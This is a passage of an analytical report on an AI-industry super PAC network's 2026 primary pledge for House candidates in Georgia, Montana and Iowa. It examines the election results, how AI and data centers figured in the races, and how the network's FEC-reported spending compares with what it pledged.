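After the primary, most observers treated Kingston as the next member of Congress. AJC's guide called the district "solidly Republican", Axios described it as safely Republican, and the Cook Political Report had given it its safest Republican rating. Even in October, *Is gerrymandering making Georgia's U.S. House races boring?* (Van Brimmer and Mitchell, 2026) reported that analysts doubted a Democratic wave could win any of the nine Georgia seats that Republicans held.

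Hollowell had worked as an organizer for Democratic causes and was also running for office for the first time. By mid-October she had raised about $265,000, compared with Kingston's $2.4 million. But Kingston won only narrowly on 3 November, with 140,266 votes to her 132,611, or 51.4 percent to 48.6 percent.

*Jim Kingston avoids upset in Coastal Georgia U.S. House race* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reports that the result was the closest in the district for decades. Hollowell led for more than three hours after the polls closed. Kingston moved ahead at about 10:20 p.m., after officials had finished counting the votes in Savannah and Liberty County, the main Democratic areas.

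Democrats won every statewide office on the Georgia ballot that day, including the governorship, and Senator Jon Ossoff won re-election, in what Van Brimmer called a "political tidal wave". Hollowell told her supporters that those victories might help candidates further down the ballot. She was also encouraged that Trump had called her a "radical" in a post on the eve of the election, because it suggested that Republicans saw her as a threat.

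The district's boundaries helped Kingston win. Van Brimmer explained that state legislators had drawn each of Georgia's 14 districts to favour one party. None of them changed hands, and only the 1st had a close result.

The statewide swing against Republicans appears to account for much of the close result. Kingston's share was 10.6 percentage points below Carter's in 2024, while the Republican share of all House votes in Georgia fell by 8.7 points. Some of the remaining 1.9 points may reflect not having a well-known incumbent in the race. In the 3rd District, for example, the share for the Republican incumbent, Brian Jack, fell by only 7.7 points.

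Pack and Steinhauser's description of the seat as "reliably Republican" was reasonable in April, and Kingston did win. But if his share had fallen by another 1.5 points, Hollowell would have won. He had warned at the April debate that the state was becoming "more and more competitive".

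## Montana's 1st District: Aaron Flint

Montana's 1st District covers the western third of the state and has about 585,000 people. It includes Missoula, Bozeman, Butte and Kalispell, which is in the heavily Republican Flathead Valley. Ryan Zinke, a Republican who was interior secretary in President Trump's first term, had represented the district since January 2023, when Montana regained a second House seat. In November 2025 Trump endorsed him for another term, but on 2 March 2026 Zinke announced he would retire, citing health concerns.

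The announcement came three months before the primary but only two days before the filing deadline, which left any Republican who had stayed out of the race because of Zinke little time to reconsider. Candidates could file from 17 February to 4 March, according to The Green Papers' *Montana 2026 General Election*.

Aaron Flint, a 46-year-old Army veteran, hosted a conservative radio talk show and had never held elected office. Thomas (2026) reported in *Democrat Sam Forstag Declares Victory in Montana's Western U.S. House Race* that Zinke had asked him to run. Flint began his campaign almost as soon as Zinke withdrew.

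### Endorsements before the pledge

Flint started with the support of Zinke, Trump, both of Montana's senators and its other House member (Lutey, *Republican Aaron Flint and Democrat Sam Forstag win Western District House primaries*). Governor Greg Gianforte and most other statewide officials joined them within 24 hours (Drew, 2026, *Flint wins GOP nomination for western Montana's US House seat*). The network announced its pledge five weeks later.

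| Date (2026) | Support for Flint |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Ryan Zinke, on the day he withdrew |
| 2–3 March | President Trump; Senators Tim Sheehy and Steve Daines; Representative Troy Downing; Governor Greg Gianforte |
| 6 April | The network's pledge |
| 27 April | House Republicans' campaign committee, which added him to a program for favoured candidates |
| 28 May | US Chamber of Commerce |
| 1 June | Trump again, on the eve of the primary |

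Outside money also reached the race before the pledge. Leadership in Action (2026), a group that had commissioned polls on Zinke's chances in January, reported to the FEC that it paid for text messages and a digital ad supporting Flint on 4 March. The running total was only $18,702, but the spending shows how quickly Zinke's supporters moved to his chosen successor.

The network backed Kingston in Georgia eight days before Trump did, but when it backed Flint in Montana, he already had the support of Trump and nearly every prominent Republican in the state. It therefore took little risk in the Montana primary and more in the November general election.

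### Four Republicans

Christi Jacobsen, Montana's second-term secretary of state, entered the race on 3 March and was the best-known of Flint's three opponents. Drew noted that in both of her statewide elections she had won more votes than any other candidate on the ballot, including Trump. Most of her fellow statewide officials still backed Flint.

Al Olszewski, a doctor and former state senator, led the Republican central committee in Flathead County. He ran for the US Senate in 2018 and for governor in 2020, and came within a few thousand votes of beating Zinke in the 2022 primary for this seat. He said he had already planned to challenge Zinke again before the retirement. The fourth candidate was Ray Curtis, an educator.

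Flint made Trump's endorsement the centre of his campaign. Hansen reports in *Flint sells populist view, Olszewski says government the issue in debate* that Flint mentioned the president almost two dozen times during a 90-minute debate in Bozeman. Only Olszewski debated him, because Jacobsen and Curtis did not attend.

Flint's financial lead was smaller than Kingston's in Georgia. By 13 May he had raised $677,089, compared with Jacobsen's $447,271 and Olszewski's $411,338, and he had spent less than either of them. That left him with $384,673 for the last three weeks, almost twice what they had combined. American Mission reported spending another $428,924 in support of Flint during the primary, according to Transformer.

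### The primary result

The Associated Press called the Republican primary for Flint less than an hour after the polls closed on 2 June. He told supporters that the call came so quickly because Trump and Zinke had backed him so strongly. The Montana Secretary of State's *2026 Statewide Primary Election Canvass* (2026) gives the official count. It bears the name of Jacobsen, who lost to Flint and whose office certified the result.

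| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron Flint | 41,170 | 50.1% |
| Christi Jacobsen | 18,877 | 23.0% |
| Al Olszewski | 16,686 | 20.3% |
| Ray Curtis | 5,479 | 6.7% |

Flint received only 64 votes more than half of the 82,212 cast. Georgia would have required a runoff if he had finished without a majority, but in Montana the candidate with the most votes wins the nomination, so the margin that mattered was his lead of 22,293 votes over Jacobsen. He finished first in 15 of the district's 16 counties and lost Pondera to Jacobsen by five votes.

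Sam Forstag won the Democratic primary on the same day with 26,276 of 70,228 votes, or 37.4 percent. Ryan Busse, the party's candidate for governor in 2024, came second with 33 percent, and two others divided the rest. Under Georgia's rules, Forstag and Busse would have met in a runoff.

Forstag was a union leader and a smokejumper, a wildland firefighter who parachutes into remote areas. He was 31 at the time of the primary and had never run for office. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont endorsed him, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York campaigned for him five days before the vote. Lutey described him as the first member of Sanders's progressive movement to win a federal primary in Montana.

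These endorsements gave Flint an obvious line of attack. Before he knew which Democrat he would face, he was already warning that the party wanted to make western Montana like the "West Coast cities" he said it had destroyed.

### A Republican-leaning seat, but not a safe one

The evidence that the seat was "reliably Republican", as Pack and Steinhauser called it, was much weaker in Montana's 1st than in Georgia's. The district had held only two House elections since it was restored, and Zinke had won both by single digits. In 2022 he received less than half the vote and beat Democrat Monica Tranel by 7,837 votes.

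| Election in the district | Republican | Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, US House | Zinke 49.6% | Tranel 46.5% |
| 2024, president | Trump 54% | Harris 43% |
| 2024, US Senate | Sheehy 49% | Tester 50% |
| 2024, US House | Zinke 52.3% | Tranel 44.6% |

Jon Tester, the Democratic incumbent, lost his Senate seat to Sheehy in 2024 but narrowly carried the western district, which Trump won by 11 points the same day. Many voters there were therefore willing to support a Democrat they liked, even in a good year for Republicans.

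Montana's statewide record may partly explain the view that the seat was safe. Siegler (2026), in *Smokejumper flips Montana house seat held by GOP for three decades*, described the November result as the end of a long period of Republican control. But for most of that period, from 1993 to 2023, Montana had only one House seat, which covered the whole state, including its much more Republican eastern half. Democrats held an earlier version of the western district for most of the half-century before 1993. Its boundaries differed somewhat, and the state has since become more Republican, so this history is only a rough guide.

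There were reasons to consider Republicans the favourites in April. The Cook Political Report's index of partisan lean put the district at R+5, meaning that it had voted about five points more Republican than the country in recent presidential elections. Drew wrote that Republicans had expected a straightforward race when Zinke seemed likely to run again. But the president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, so a five-point lean offered limited protection, and Zinke's retirement had removed the advantage of incumbency.

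Polls also suggested that the Republican lead was shrinking. In January a Republican firm found Zinke 10 points ahead of Forstag. A Democratic firm gave Flint a five-point lead in early May, and another found the two men tied in late June. Partisan firms' polls often favour their own side, so the apparent decline may partly reflect who paid for them. By autumn, however, independent forecasters also saw a close race. The Cook Political Report rated it a toss-up by mid-October, as did Inside Elections at the end of that month. Sabato's Crystal Ball, a forecast from the University of Virginia, rated it as leaning Democratic on the day before the election.

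Montana's 1st was therefore not a safe seat. The network was supporting Flint, a likely nominee, but the nomination alone would not make him likely to win the general election.

### Forstag's victory

Forstag won on 3 November by 10,278 votes, or 3.8 percentage points:

| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Forstag | Democratic | 135,132 | 50.5% |
| Aaron Flint | Republican | 124,854 | 46.6% |
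| Nick Sheedy | Libertarian | 7,721 | 2.9% |

Flint would have lost even if every Libertarian voter had chosen him. He conceded around midnight, while Flathead County, the largest Republican stronghold in the district, was still counting votes. He won that county by 11,256 votes, but Forstag won Missoula County by 24,057 and Gallatin County, which includes Bozeman, by 12,517. As Mabie and Fairbanks (2026) pointed out in *Democrat Sam Forstag claims victory over Flint in Western House flip*, the last Democrat to win a House election in Montana was Pat Williams in 1994, the year Forstag was born.

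Thomas wrote that Forstag appeared to have ridden a national Democratic wave as voters across the country rejected the Trump administration. The returns support this explanation. Flint's share was 5.7 points below Zinke's in 2024, a smaller drop than the 6.7-point fall in the Republican share of all House votes in Montana. His own weaknesses as a candidate are therefore unlikely to be the main reason he lost.

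Flint received 1,752 more votes than Zinke had in 2022, the previous midterm, while Forstag received 19,867 more than Tranel had. Republicans lost the seat because the Democratic vote grew far more than their own. Either new voters turned out or some people switched parties.

Forstag's campaign may have helped with both groups. He talked mostly about the cost of living and his own struggle to build a life in Montana as a young person. Lutey (2026), in *Can Sam Forstag’s working-class pitch prevail in tight U.S. House race?*, summed up his message as labor, health care, tax reform and "blue-collar grit". He also sought Republican support. Former governor Marc Racicot, who once chaired the Republican National Committee, and former Republican state legislator Brian Putnam endorsed him. Political scientist Jessi Bennion had told Thomas's newspaper, the Flathead Beacon, that such appeals could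 be critical in a close race.

Forstag had also raised more money by 14 October, $4.3 million to Flint's $2.9 million, reversing the usual Republican advantage in a seat the party already held. Trump, Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson travelled to Montana in the final weeks, which suggests that national Republicans no longer considered the seat safe.

The wave changed the winner in Montana's western district but made little practical difference in the safe eastern one. Downing won the eastern district by 26 points, and leaders of both parties could point to victories afterwards, according to *Montana Republican, Democratic leaders both say they had successes in 2026 elections* (Ambarian, 2026).

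### AI and data centers in the campaign

None of these explanations involves AI. Around the start of September, however, Ambarian (2026) reported in *Montana U.S. Senate candidates discuss how to manage data centers, AI* that AI and data centers had become big topics in Montana politics in recent months. As in Georgia, much of this attention came after the primary, when the network's early support for Flint could no longer affect his nomination.

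At a televised debate in Missoula on 13 October, Flint and Forstag each accused the other of being too soft on data centers, according to *Sparks fly between Flint and Forstag in MT-01 debate* (Lloyd, 2026). Presenting himself as the tougher critic was awkward for Flint because the AI industry had helped him. Two months earlier, the network that backed him had set up Building the Future, its super PAC for supporters of data centers.

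Flint's criticism of data centers did not necessarily conflict with the network's main aim. Since the White House plan would leave data center zoning to the states, a member of Congress could oppose a data center near Missoula and still vote to override New York's RAISE Act. That vote on preemption could matter more to the network's donors than a local project, though voters worried about electricity bills or land might care more about a candidate's position on data centers.

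There is little public evidence of whether Flint would have cast that vote. As with Kingston, the clearest indication is Moffatt's general remark about the network's candidates. Flint's general message offers few clues. Lutey (2026), in *Western District House candidate Aaron Flint comes out swinging*, portrayed him as a fighter who believed Montana was under threat, which could make him suspicious of both Washington and liberal states that write their own AI laws.

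Jacobsen also said little on record about AI regulation, and she was out of the race before data centers became a major subject. Forstag's accusation in October indicates that he favors stricter treatment of data centers, but not what he thinks about preemption. Neither Flint nor his two main opponents seem to have made the network's support a central campaign issue.

Other critics did raise the industry's money as an issue. Busse, who had lost the Democratic primary to Forstag, published *Data Center Billionaires Brag About Buying A Congressional Candidate in Montana* (2026) on 17 October. He argued that opposition in places like Montana had alarmed technology billionaires because it threatened their fortunes and might lead to regulation. Busse was writing as a partisan, and his post is better evidence of how Democrats hoped to use the issue than of how many voters cared about it.

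An anonymous satirical website, *Flint For Montana's Millionaires*, imitated a campaign page and listed the "AI Industry" among Flint's largest backers, next to American Mission's logo. Its amounts are unreliable. It also lists a League of Conservation Voters fund as a backer, although the League's political arm had endorsed Busse in the Democratic primary, so the site may have confused spending against Flint with spending for him. Still, it shows that critics could use the network's name on an FEC filing to attack a candidate.

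The eastern district provides a rough test of how much opposition to data centers could help a candidate. Brian Miller, the Democrat there, made it central to his campaign, calling for stricter rules on new construction and accusing the industry of hiding its plans (Ambarian, 2026, *Democrat Brian Miller makes data centers focus of eastern congressional district campaign*). Miller won 32.3 percent, 1.7 points less than the Democratic candidate in 2024, while Forstag gained 5.9 points in the west with a broader economic message.

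The comparison is far from exact because Miller had raised only about $31,000 by the end of September and an independent candidate with Tester's support took 7.8 percent of the vote. The data center issue may have helped Miller, but not enough to overcome those disadvantages. Still, his result gives no reason to think that the issue alone could have won Forstag the election.

Forstag will take office in January 2027. His plans include rebuilding the federal agencies that manage public land, preparing better for wildfires and protecting Montana's public lands, according to *A Wildland Firefighter Ends Montana Democrats’ Three-Decade Drought in the US House* (Hossain, 2026). The network had hoped for an ally in the seat but will instead have to persuade a Democrat who owes it nothing and who campaigned against its candidate as too soft on data centers.

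## Iowa's 4th District: Chris McGowan

Iowa's 4th District covers 36 counties, mostly in the northwest of the state, and includes Sioux City, Council Bluffs and Ames. The seat opened because Randy Feenstra, its three-term Republican representative, ran for governor after Governor Kim Reynolds decided not to seek re-election. President Trump endorsed Feenstra on 29 May 2026, four days before the primary, according to News From The States' *President Donald Trump endorses U.S. Rep. Randy Feenstra for Iowa governor* (2026). Feenstra still lost the primary to Zach Lahn, a business owner, and will leave Congress in January.

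In June 2025, Chris McGowan, then 58, became the first Republican to start a campaign for the House seat. He told Iowa Public Radio (2025) that the opening had allowed him to step into politics. Since 2011 he had been president of the Siouxland Chamber of Commerce, a business association based in Sioux City, and of a related group that promotes jobs in the area where Iowa, Nebraska and South Dakota meet. He is also a lawyer and a veteran of the Iowa Air National Guard, where he spent some time as an intelligence officer.

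### The Republican field and the filing deadline

Pack and Steinhauser wrote on 6 April that all three of the network's candidates faced primary challengers. In Iowa, that had been true until a few weeks earlier. Five other Republicans had run against McGowan at some point:

| Candidate | Background | Left the race | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Larsen | Farmer and land appraiser | By 29 September 2025 | Endorsed McGowan, citing shared values |
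| Douglas Jensen | Veteran | 15 December 2025 | The military was sending his wife overseas |
| Matt Windschitl | Former majority leader of the Iowa House | 6 February 2026 | "Recent developments in the race" |
| Christian Schlaefer | Software consultant | 9 March 2026 | Campaign was "not where it needs to be" |
| Ryan Rhodes | Founder of the Iowa Tea Party, a conservative group | Week of 9 March 2026 | None reported; endorsed McGowan |

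Iowa news outlets usually counted only four rivals, leaving out Larsen, as KCRG did in *How President Trump tried to influence key Iowa primary races* (2026). North Iowa Now (2025) reported Larsen's withdrawal at the end of September. *Republican Jensen drops out of Iowa 4th congressional district race* (Hayworth, 2025) covered the second withdrawal.

Candidates could file from 23 February until 5 p.m. on 13 March, according to the Iowa Secretary of State's *Candidate List* (2026). After the deadline, Siouxland Public Media's *Republicans Carlin and McGowan of Sioux City running for 2026 federal office* (2026) reported that McGowan had no Republican opponent and that Rhodes had apparently not submitted his papers. State officials then reviewed the candidates' petitions and accepted McGowan as the only Republican, according to Wilson's *McGowan is Only Republican Left in 4th District Primary*.

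A withdrawal or successful objection could still have changed the list, but only by removing a name. The state was due to publish the final version on 31 March, according to Warren County's *2026 Primary Candidate List* (2026). McGowan therefore had no opponent on the day of the pledge, 24 days after the filing deadline and six days after the final list was due.

The Fox News statement was wrong about Iowa. It could loosely mean that McGowan had faced challengers earlier in the campaign, but Pack and Steinhauser also wrote that outside money could decide the three contests, and money could not decide a primary with one candidate.

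The cause of the error is unknown, but it may have come from an outdated list. A version of the *Chris McGowan* page on Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, predates the filing deadline. It still shows Rhodes and Schlaefer in the primary and also lists Feenstra.

The network may also have started planning while McGowan still had opponents, although Moffatt's explanation for the expansion makes this less likely. He attributed the expansion to the network's success in earlier primaries, including those in Illinois on 17 March, four days after filing closed in Iowa.

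### Whether endorsements cleared the field

McGowan announced Trump's endorsement late on 4 February, after a phone call from the president, according to McNett (2026), in *Sioux City’s Chris McGowan touts Trump endorsement in 4th Congressional District race*. Radio Iowa's *Windschitl ends campaign for Iowa’s 4th district seat* (2026) dated the endorsement a day later. Windschitl withdrew and endorsed McGowan on 6 February. He had stepped down as Iowa House majority leader in July 2025 to run for Congress, and his successor, Bobby Kaufmann, also endorsed McGowan.

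The campaign's website, McGowan for Iowa's *Endorsements* (2026), featured a new supporter each Monday and posted House Speaker Mike Johnson's endorsement on 16 February. Johnson may have endorsed McGowan earlier, because the site posted Trump's endorsement five days after McGowan announced it and Windschitl's after 17 days.

After the June primary, KIWA's *Fourth District Congressional Race Features McGowan and Dawson* reported that McGowan had cleared the field after receiving Trump's endorsement. The endorsement is a reasonable explanation for Windschitl's leaving the race two days later, although his campaign was already weak. He had raised no money in the last three months of 2025 and only $67,425 in total, according to Little Village's *Windschitl ends 4th District campaign*.

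The endorsement explains less about the other four. Larsen and Jensen had left the race before it. Schlaefer stayed for almost five weeks after it and blamed the state of his campaign when he quit (Allen, 2026, *Republican Candidate Suspends Campaign in Iowa’s 4th District Race*). He had raised just $7,710 in the last quarter of 2025.

Rhodes was the only rival with comparable fundraising. He raised $131,612 in the same quarter to McGowan's $136,275, though McGowan ended it with about twice as much cash. Rhodes stayed in the race for about five weeks after Trump endorsed McGowan. The filing deadline probably influenced his decision to withdraw, and Schlaefer's, because each had to submit a petition or drop out. Trump's endorsement would have hurt their chances, but neither withdrawal can be attributed to it alone.

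In other Iowa primaries, some candidates stayed in the race even though Trump backed an opponent. He endorsed Joe Mitchell in the 2nd District in late January, but state senator Charlie McClintock remained on the ballot despite having raised only $806 in the previous quarter. Former state senator Jim Carlin stayed in the US Senate primary against Ashley Hinson, whom Trump backed.

McGowan was already well ahead when Trump endorsed him. By mid-December, he had posted endorsements on his website from prominent House Republicans Jim Jordan, Tom Emmer and Steve Scalise. Terry Branstad, Iowa's longest-serving governor, endorsed him in January. Jordan and Johnson also supported Kingston in Georgia, so the network backed the same candidates as the party's House leaders in both states.

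Consultants who had worked for Trump's campaigns started helping McGowan much earlier. They ran a super PAC called Iowa Always, which registered with the FEC in July 2025 to support him, according to NOTUS's *Trump Consultants Rally Around Chris McGowan for Congress*. NOTUS expected a heated primary at the time, which gave the group a clear purpose. Leading the Future announced its support about nine months later, when the contest was over, so its pledge cannot explain why any of McGowan's rivals left.

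### Reasons to back an unopposed candidate

American Mission reported spending on McGowan even though his nomination was no longer in doubt. The network does not appear to have explained why, but a super PAC can benefit from supporting a candidate who has effectively already won.

One benefit of backing McGowan was that he was certain to add a win to the network's record, because he had no primary opponent. Someone who read only that all three candidates had won their primaries might credit the network with three successes. Moffatt's emphasis on the network's earlier wins is some evidence that it cared about its record, but it is an inference that the network chose McGowan for this reason.

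By supporting McGowan in April, the network could also introduce itself to him nine months before he was likely to take office in Congress. Such early contact fits its stated aim of building a "deep bench" of allies. The coordination rules do not prevent a candidate from discussing AI policy with a super PAC's donors, but there is no record of whether anyone from the network did so with McGowan.

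The network may also have hoped for goodwill, though this is harder to demonstrate. McGowan could see in FEC reports who had paid for ads supporting him, and he might be more willing to listen to that group later. But he had little reason to feel he owed it his seat. Kingston, who barely avoided a runoff, could more plausibly believe that outside advertising had helped him.

A more practical explanation is that spring ads could make McGowan, a first-time candidate, better known before November. The district had once been competitive. *Iowa 4th District* (Luhmann, 2026) notes that Democrat J.D. Scholten came within three percentage points of winning it in 2018. But Iowa has since redrawn its districts, and forecasters considered the seat solidly Republican in 2026. Flint needed the money more than McGowan did if the network was mainly concerned with the general election.

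Supporting McGowan also carried little risk. In a contested primary, a super PAC can spend heavily and lose, and it may offend the winner, but neither could happen here. The main drawback was that the money could have gone to a race where it might have affected the outcome.

### AI and data centers in the campaign

McGowan seems to have made no prominent statement about AI, data centers or state AI laws. Moffatt's general remark about the network's candidates is the best public clue to his views, as it is for Kingston and Flint.

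McGowan's background suggests that he would be sympathetic to the industry. As head of the chamber, he worked to attract companies to the Sioux City area, and a fellow development official credited him with deals that brought in billions of dollars of investment. Data centers are investments of this kind. In his endorsement, Trump predicted that McGowan would cut taxes and regulations, and Kaufmann praised his commitment to removing unnecessary bureaucracy.

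None of this shows how McGowan would vote on federal preemption, for the same reasons as with Kingston. He also used populist language at the start of his campaign, promising to put American workers, farmers and families ahead of "the global elites", a phrase that a critic of the AI industry could easily apply to the network's donors.

McGowan came closest to discussing AI when he talked about energy in his first debate with Dave Dawson, the Democratic nominee, on 30 September. He argued that producing more energy domestically would lower the price of groceries and other goods, and he called for completing the Keystone XL oil pipeline, according to Times Republican's *Chris McGowan, Dave Dawson share plans to lower fuel costs* (2026). Greater energy production could also help companies that need power for data centers, but McGowan's argument was about the cost of fuel for transport.

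At the Iowa State Fair in August, McGowan spoke at length about military force. He said the government should be "extremely prudent" about entering wars but declined to say whether the war with Iran had met that standard, according to News From The States' *4th District GOP candidate Chris McGowan says US must be ‘prudent’* (2026). The subject was personal for him because five of his six children were serving in the armed forces.

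Dawson, a former state legislator and prosecutor, also said little about AI. He promised to act against corporate monopolies that hurt farmers, small businesses and consumers. Those could include technology companies, but he campaigned mainly on health care, wages and the cost of living. After his primary he also criticized tariffs and cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, according to KLEM's *Local candidates McGowan, Dawson to compete for Iowa’s 4th congressional district*.

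### A Republican seat in a Democratic year

Dawson won a three-way Democratic primary on 2 June with 39.1 percent of the vote in unofficial results. He had raised just over $34,000, while McGowan had raised more than $500,000 by the end of 2025. Dawson tried to make up for this by holding town halls in all 36 counties, but Republicans had a large lead in voter registration. In October, *Iowa's 4th District is a Republican stronghold* (Brummer, 2026) described the seat as the state's most conservative and McGowan as the favourite.

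McGowan won on 3 November. Republicans had held all four of Iowa's House seats before the election, and his was the only one they kept, according to NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Democrats flip three U.S. House seats in Iowa, Republicans retain fourth district* (2026).

| Iowa district | Republican candidate | Democratic candidate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Mariannette Miller-Meeks, incumbent | Christina Bohannan | Bohannan |
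| 2nd | Joe Mitchell, open seat | Lindsay James | James |
| 3rd | Zach Nunn, incumbent | Sarah Trone Garriott | Trone Garriott |
| 4th | Chris McGowan, open seat | Dave Dawson | McGowan |

The 2nd District is the most useful comparison. It was also an open seat, and Mitchell, like McGowan, had Trump's endorsement and had raised more than his rivals in both parties by the end of 2025, but he lost. The 4th District's stronger Republican lean is the most obvious reason for the different result, although Dawson's lack of money probably also helped McGowan.

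Pack and Steinhauser's description "reliably Republican" proved more accurate in Iowa than in Montana or Georgia. McGowan will be the only Republican among Iowa's four House members when he takes office in January 2027. As a new member of the minority party, he will have limited influence over any AI bill, whatever he decides about preemption.

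## The pledge compared with the reported spending

American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, probably spent more on the three primaries than the $1.5 million the network had pledged. The most complete tally of spending in its FEC filings is about $1.87 million: $960,428 for Kingston, about $877,000 for Flint and $34,665 for McGowan. Figures from May totaled only about $1.03 million because they left out most of the money for Flint.

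### From donor to advertisement

Donors gave money to Leading the Future, which gave money to American Mission, which then paid Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Summit Ridge presumably paid the broadcasters, printers and other firms that made and delivered the ads, but American Mission's filings do not list those firms.

The first step appears in Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers January to March. The super PAC started the year with $39.3 million. It received $25 million from a16z Capital Management, an Andreessen Horowitz company, and $225,222 in bank interest. On 24 February it sent $5 million each to American Mission and Think Big, and on 4 March it sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state elections. It spent about $352,000 on consultants, lawyers and insurance. That left $51.1 million on 31 March, six days before the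 pledge.

Leading the Future reported no independent expenditures of its own, so a search of the FEC's records under that name would have turned up no ads about Kingston, Flint or McGowan.

American Mission ended 2025 with $4.99 million, according to the FEC. After the February transfer and its spending in other races, it had roughly $6.8 million left at the end of March, more than four times the pledge.

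The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that presses for stricter enforcement of campaign finance law, said in a complaint to the FEC that American Mission had reported $4,123,003 in independent expenditures by the end of April, all paid to Summit Ridge.

### How to read a 24/48-hour report

A filing that American Mission made three days before the pledge shows what these reports contain. It concerns Clay Fuller, the Republican candidate in a special election in Georgia's 14th District. The main entries in American Mission's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) are:

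| Entry | 3 April filing | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC, Reno, Nevada | The company that received the money |
| Date of disbursement | 31 March | When American Mission paid or agreed to pay |
| Date of public distribution | 2 April | When the message reached voters |
| Amount | $250,000 | This payment only |
| Purpose | Media placement and text messaging | The service, in general terms |
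| Candidate | Clay Fuller, supported | Whom the message was about, and on which side |
| Year to date | $686,580 | Everything American Mission had spent on this election |

The treasurer, Britney Gonzalez, also certified under penalty of perjury that American Mission had not coordinated the spending with a candidate or party.

The amount of a payment and the year-to-date total are easy to confuse. American Mission had already reported payments of $94,636 and $341,943 for Fuller on 20 March, and the new $250,000 brought the total to $686,580. Counting only the latest payment leaves out nearly $437,000. Adding up the totals from successive reports overstates the spending because it counts the early payments more than once.

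American Mission's reported total for Harriet Hageman, a Republican in Wyoming, rose from $56,452 on 25 July to $333,254 on 26 July. The first filing listed $48,952 for text messages and $7,500 for production, and the second added $276,803 for media placement.

The total covers a single election, so it does not carry over from the primary to the general election. The form does not include the text of the ad or the station that broadcast it, and "media placement" could mean television, online video or both.

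### Spending on each candidate

The Georgia figure is the most certain. The complaint lists a payment of $951,928 to Summit Ridge for media placement on 17 April and another of $8,500 for media production on 20 April. These add up to the $960,428 that Transformer reports for Kingston. American Mission made the larger payment three days after Trump endorsed Kingston and ten days before early voting began. Transformer reported the same total after the primary, so American Mission seems to have spent nothing more in the final month.

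For Montana, the published figures range from $36,000 to $877,000. The lowest comes from Guardrails Alliance (2026), the super PAC that campaigns for stricter AI rules, which published a page about the network's money. Transformer gives $428,924. The highest figure comes from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a website with a dated log of filings up to 22 June. Its entries for Flint explain the other two figures:

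| Date in the log | New spending for Flint | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | $429,000 | $429,000 |
| 8 May | $36,000 on mailers | $465,000 |
| 11 May | $36,000 on mailers | $501,000 |
| 18 May | $54,000 on mailers | $555,000 |
| 25 May | $322,000 since 18 May | $877,000 |

Guardrails Alliance's figure of $36,000 matches a single round of mailers, and Transformer's $428,924 matches only the first filing. The log is therefore the best guide to Flint's total, although it may be somewhat too high. It listed $26.3 million in independent expenditures for the whole network on 22 June, while Citation Needed reported only $24.7 million in early July.

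The Iowa figure is the smallest and the least complete. Transformer listed $34,665 for McGowan on 21 May, 12 days before the primary. The log has no entry for spending on him, so there may have been a later payment that it doesn't include. But McGowan had no opponent, so American Mission had little reason to spend heavily in the last days of his primary.

The choice of Flint figure decides whether the network appears to have kept its promise:

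| | With Guardrails Alliance's figure for Flint | With Transformer's figure | With the log's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingston | $960,428 | $960,428 | $960,428 |
| Flint | $36,000 | $428,924 | $877,000 |
| McGowan | $34,665 | $34,665 | $34,665 |
| Total | $1.03 million | $1.42 million | $1.87 million |
| Share of the pledge | 69% | 95% | 125% |
| Georgia's share of the total | 93% | 67% | 51% |

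The network most likely met the pledge and then exceeded it by about $370,000. According to the log's dates, Kingston and Flint alone had received $1.5 million in support by 18 May, the day before Georgia's primary and six weeks after the announcement. Even if the large increase logged on 25 May is an error, the three candidates' total would still be nearly $1.6 million. If Transformer's figure is right, the network fell short by $76,000, a small gap given that the pledge was a round number given to a reporter.

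An equal split would have given each candidate $500,000 in support. Kingston and Flint each received much more than that, while McGowan received about 7 percent of it.

All these amounts are for the primaries, as was the April pledge. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that the network had spent $7.4 million on general election races across the country by 26 October. Stan reported that the AI super PACs' biggest general election bet was in South Carolina. It is unclear how much, if any, the network spent on Kingston, Flint or McGowan in the autumn. Any such spending would be on top of the primary totals.

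### Why the early figures fell short

In the May figures, the network's spending was about $470,000 less than it had pledged. Missing filings are the most likely explanation, since the log has additional entries for Flint that total about $841,000.

The largest of those entries may have been late to appear in the FEC's data. The log dates Flint's first $429,000 to 23 April, but the Campaign Legal Center found no such payment when it searched the data on 30 April. The log also lists the entry among others from early May, which suggests the compiler added it then. American Mission may have filed late, or the FEC may have taken several days to process the report.

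The FEC's candidate page, *Flint, Aaron*, draws its outside spending totals from committees' regular monthly, quarterly and semi-annual reports and leaves out the 24/48-hour reports. A person who checked that page shortly before the primary could have missed spending that American Mission had already disclosed elsewhere on the FEC's website.

Costs that American Mission did not assign to a race are too small to explain the apparent shortfall. By the end of April, it had reported $243,185 in operating costs since its creation for its work in every state. Even if it had spent all of that on these three candidates, nearly half of the shortfall would remain. The nonprofit Build American AI could have paid for other ads that never appeared in FEC records, but there is no evidence that it did so in these districts.

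A change of plan may explain how the network divided the money, but not the apparent shortfall. The network may have cut McGowan's share after learning that he had no opponent, or it may always have intended to spend little on him. In Georgia, American Mission bought nearly all its advertising at once. In Montana, it added money in several steps, with more than a third of the total coming in roughly the last two weeks before the primary, which suggests it adjusted its spending there as the race went on.

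The network had also exceeded an earlier pledge. On 11 March it promised $500,000 for Fuller, according to the log, and by 2 April American Mission had spent $686,580 on him, 37 percent more. The network may prefer to announce figures it can comfortably exceed, but two cases are too few to establish a habit.

### The fundraising totals

Fox News reported in April that Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million in 2025 and had more than $70 million in the bank at the start of 2026. FEC reports account for much less. Leading the Future itself raised $50.3 million in 2025 and had $39.3 million on 1 January 2026.

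Leading the Future and its two affiliated super PACs together had no more than $49.6 million on that date, at least $20 million less than the figure in Fox News. American Mission had just under $5 million. Think Big had at most $5.4 million, since it had received $5 million from Leading the Future and $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway and had already spent at least $118,350.

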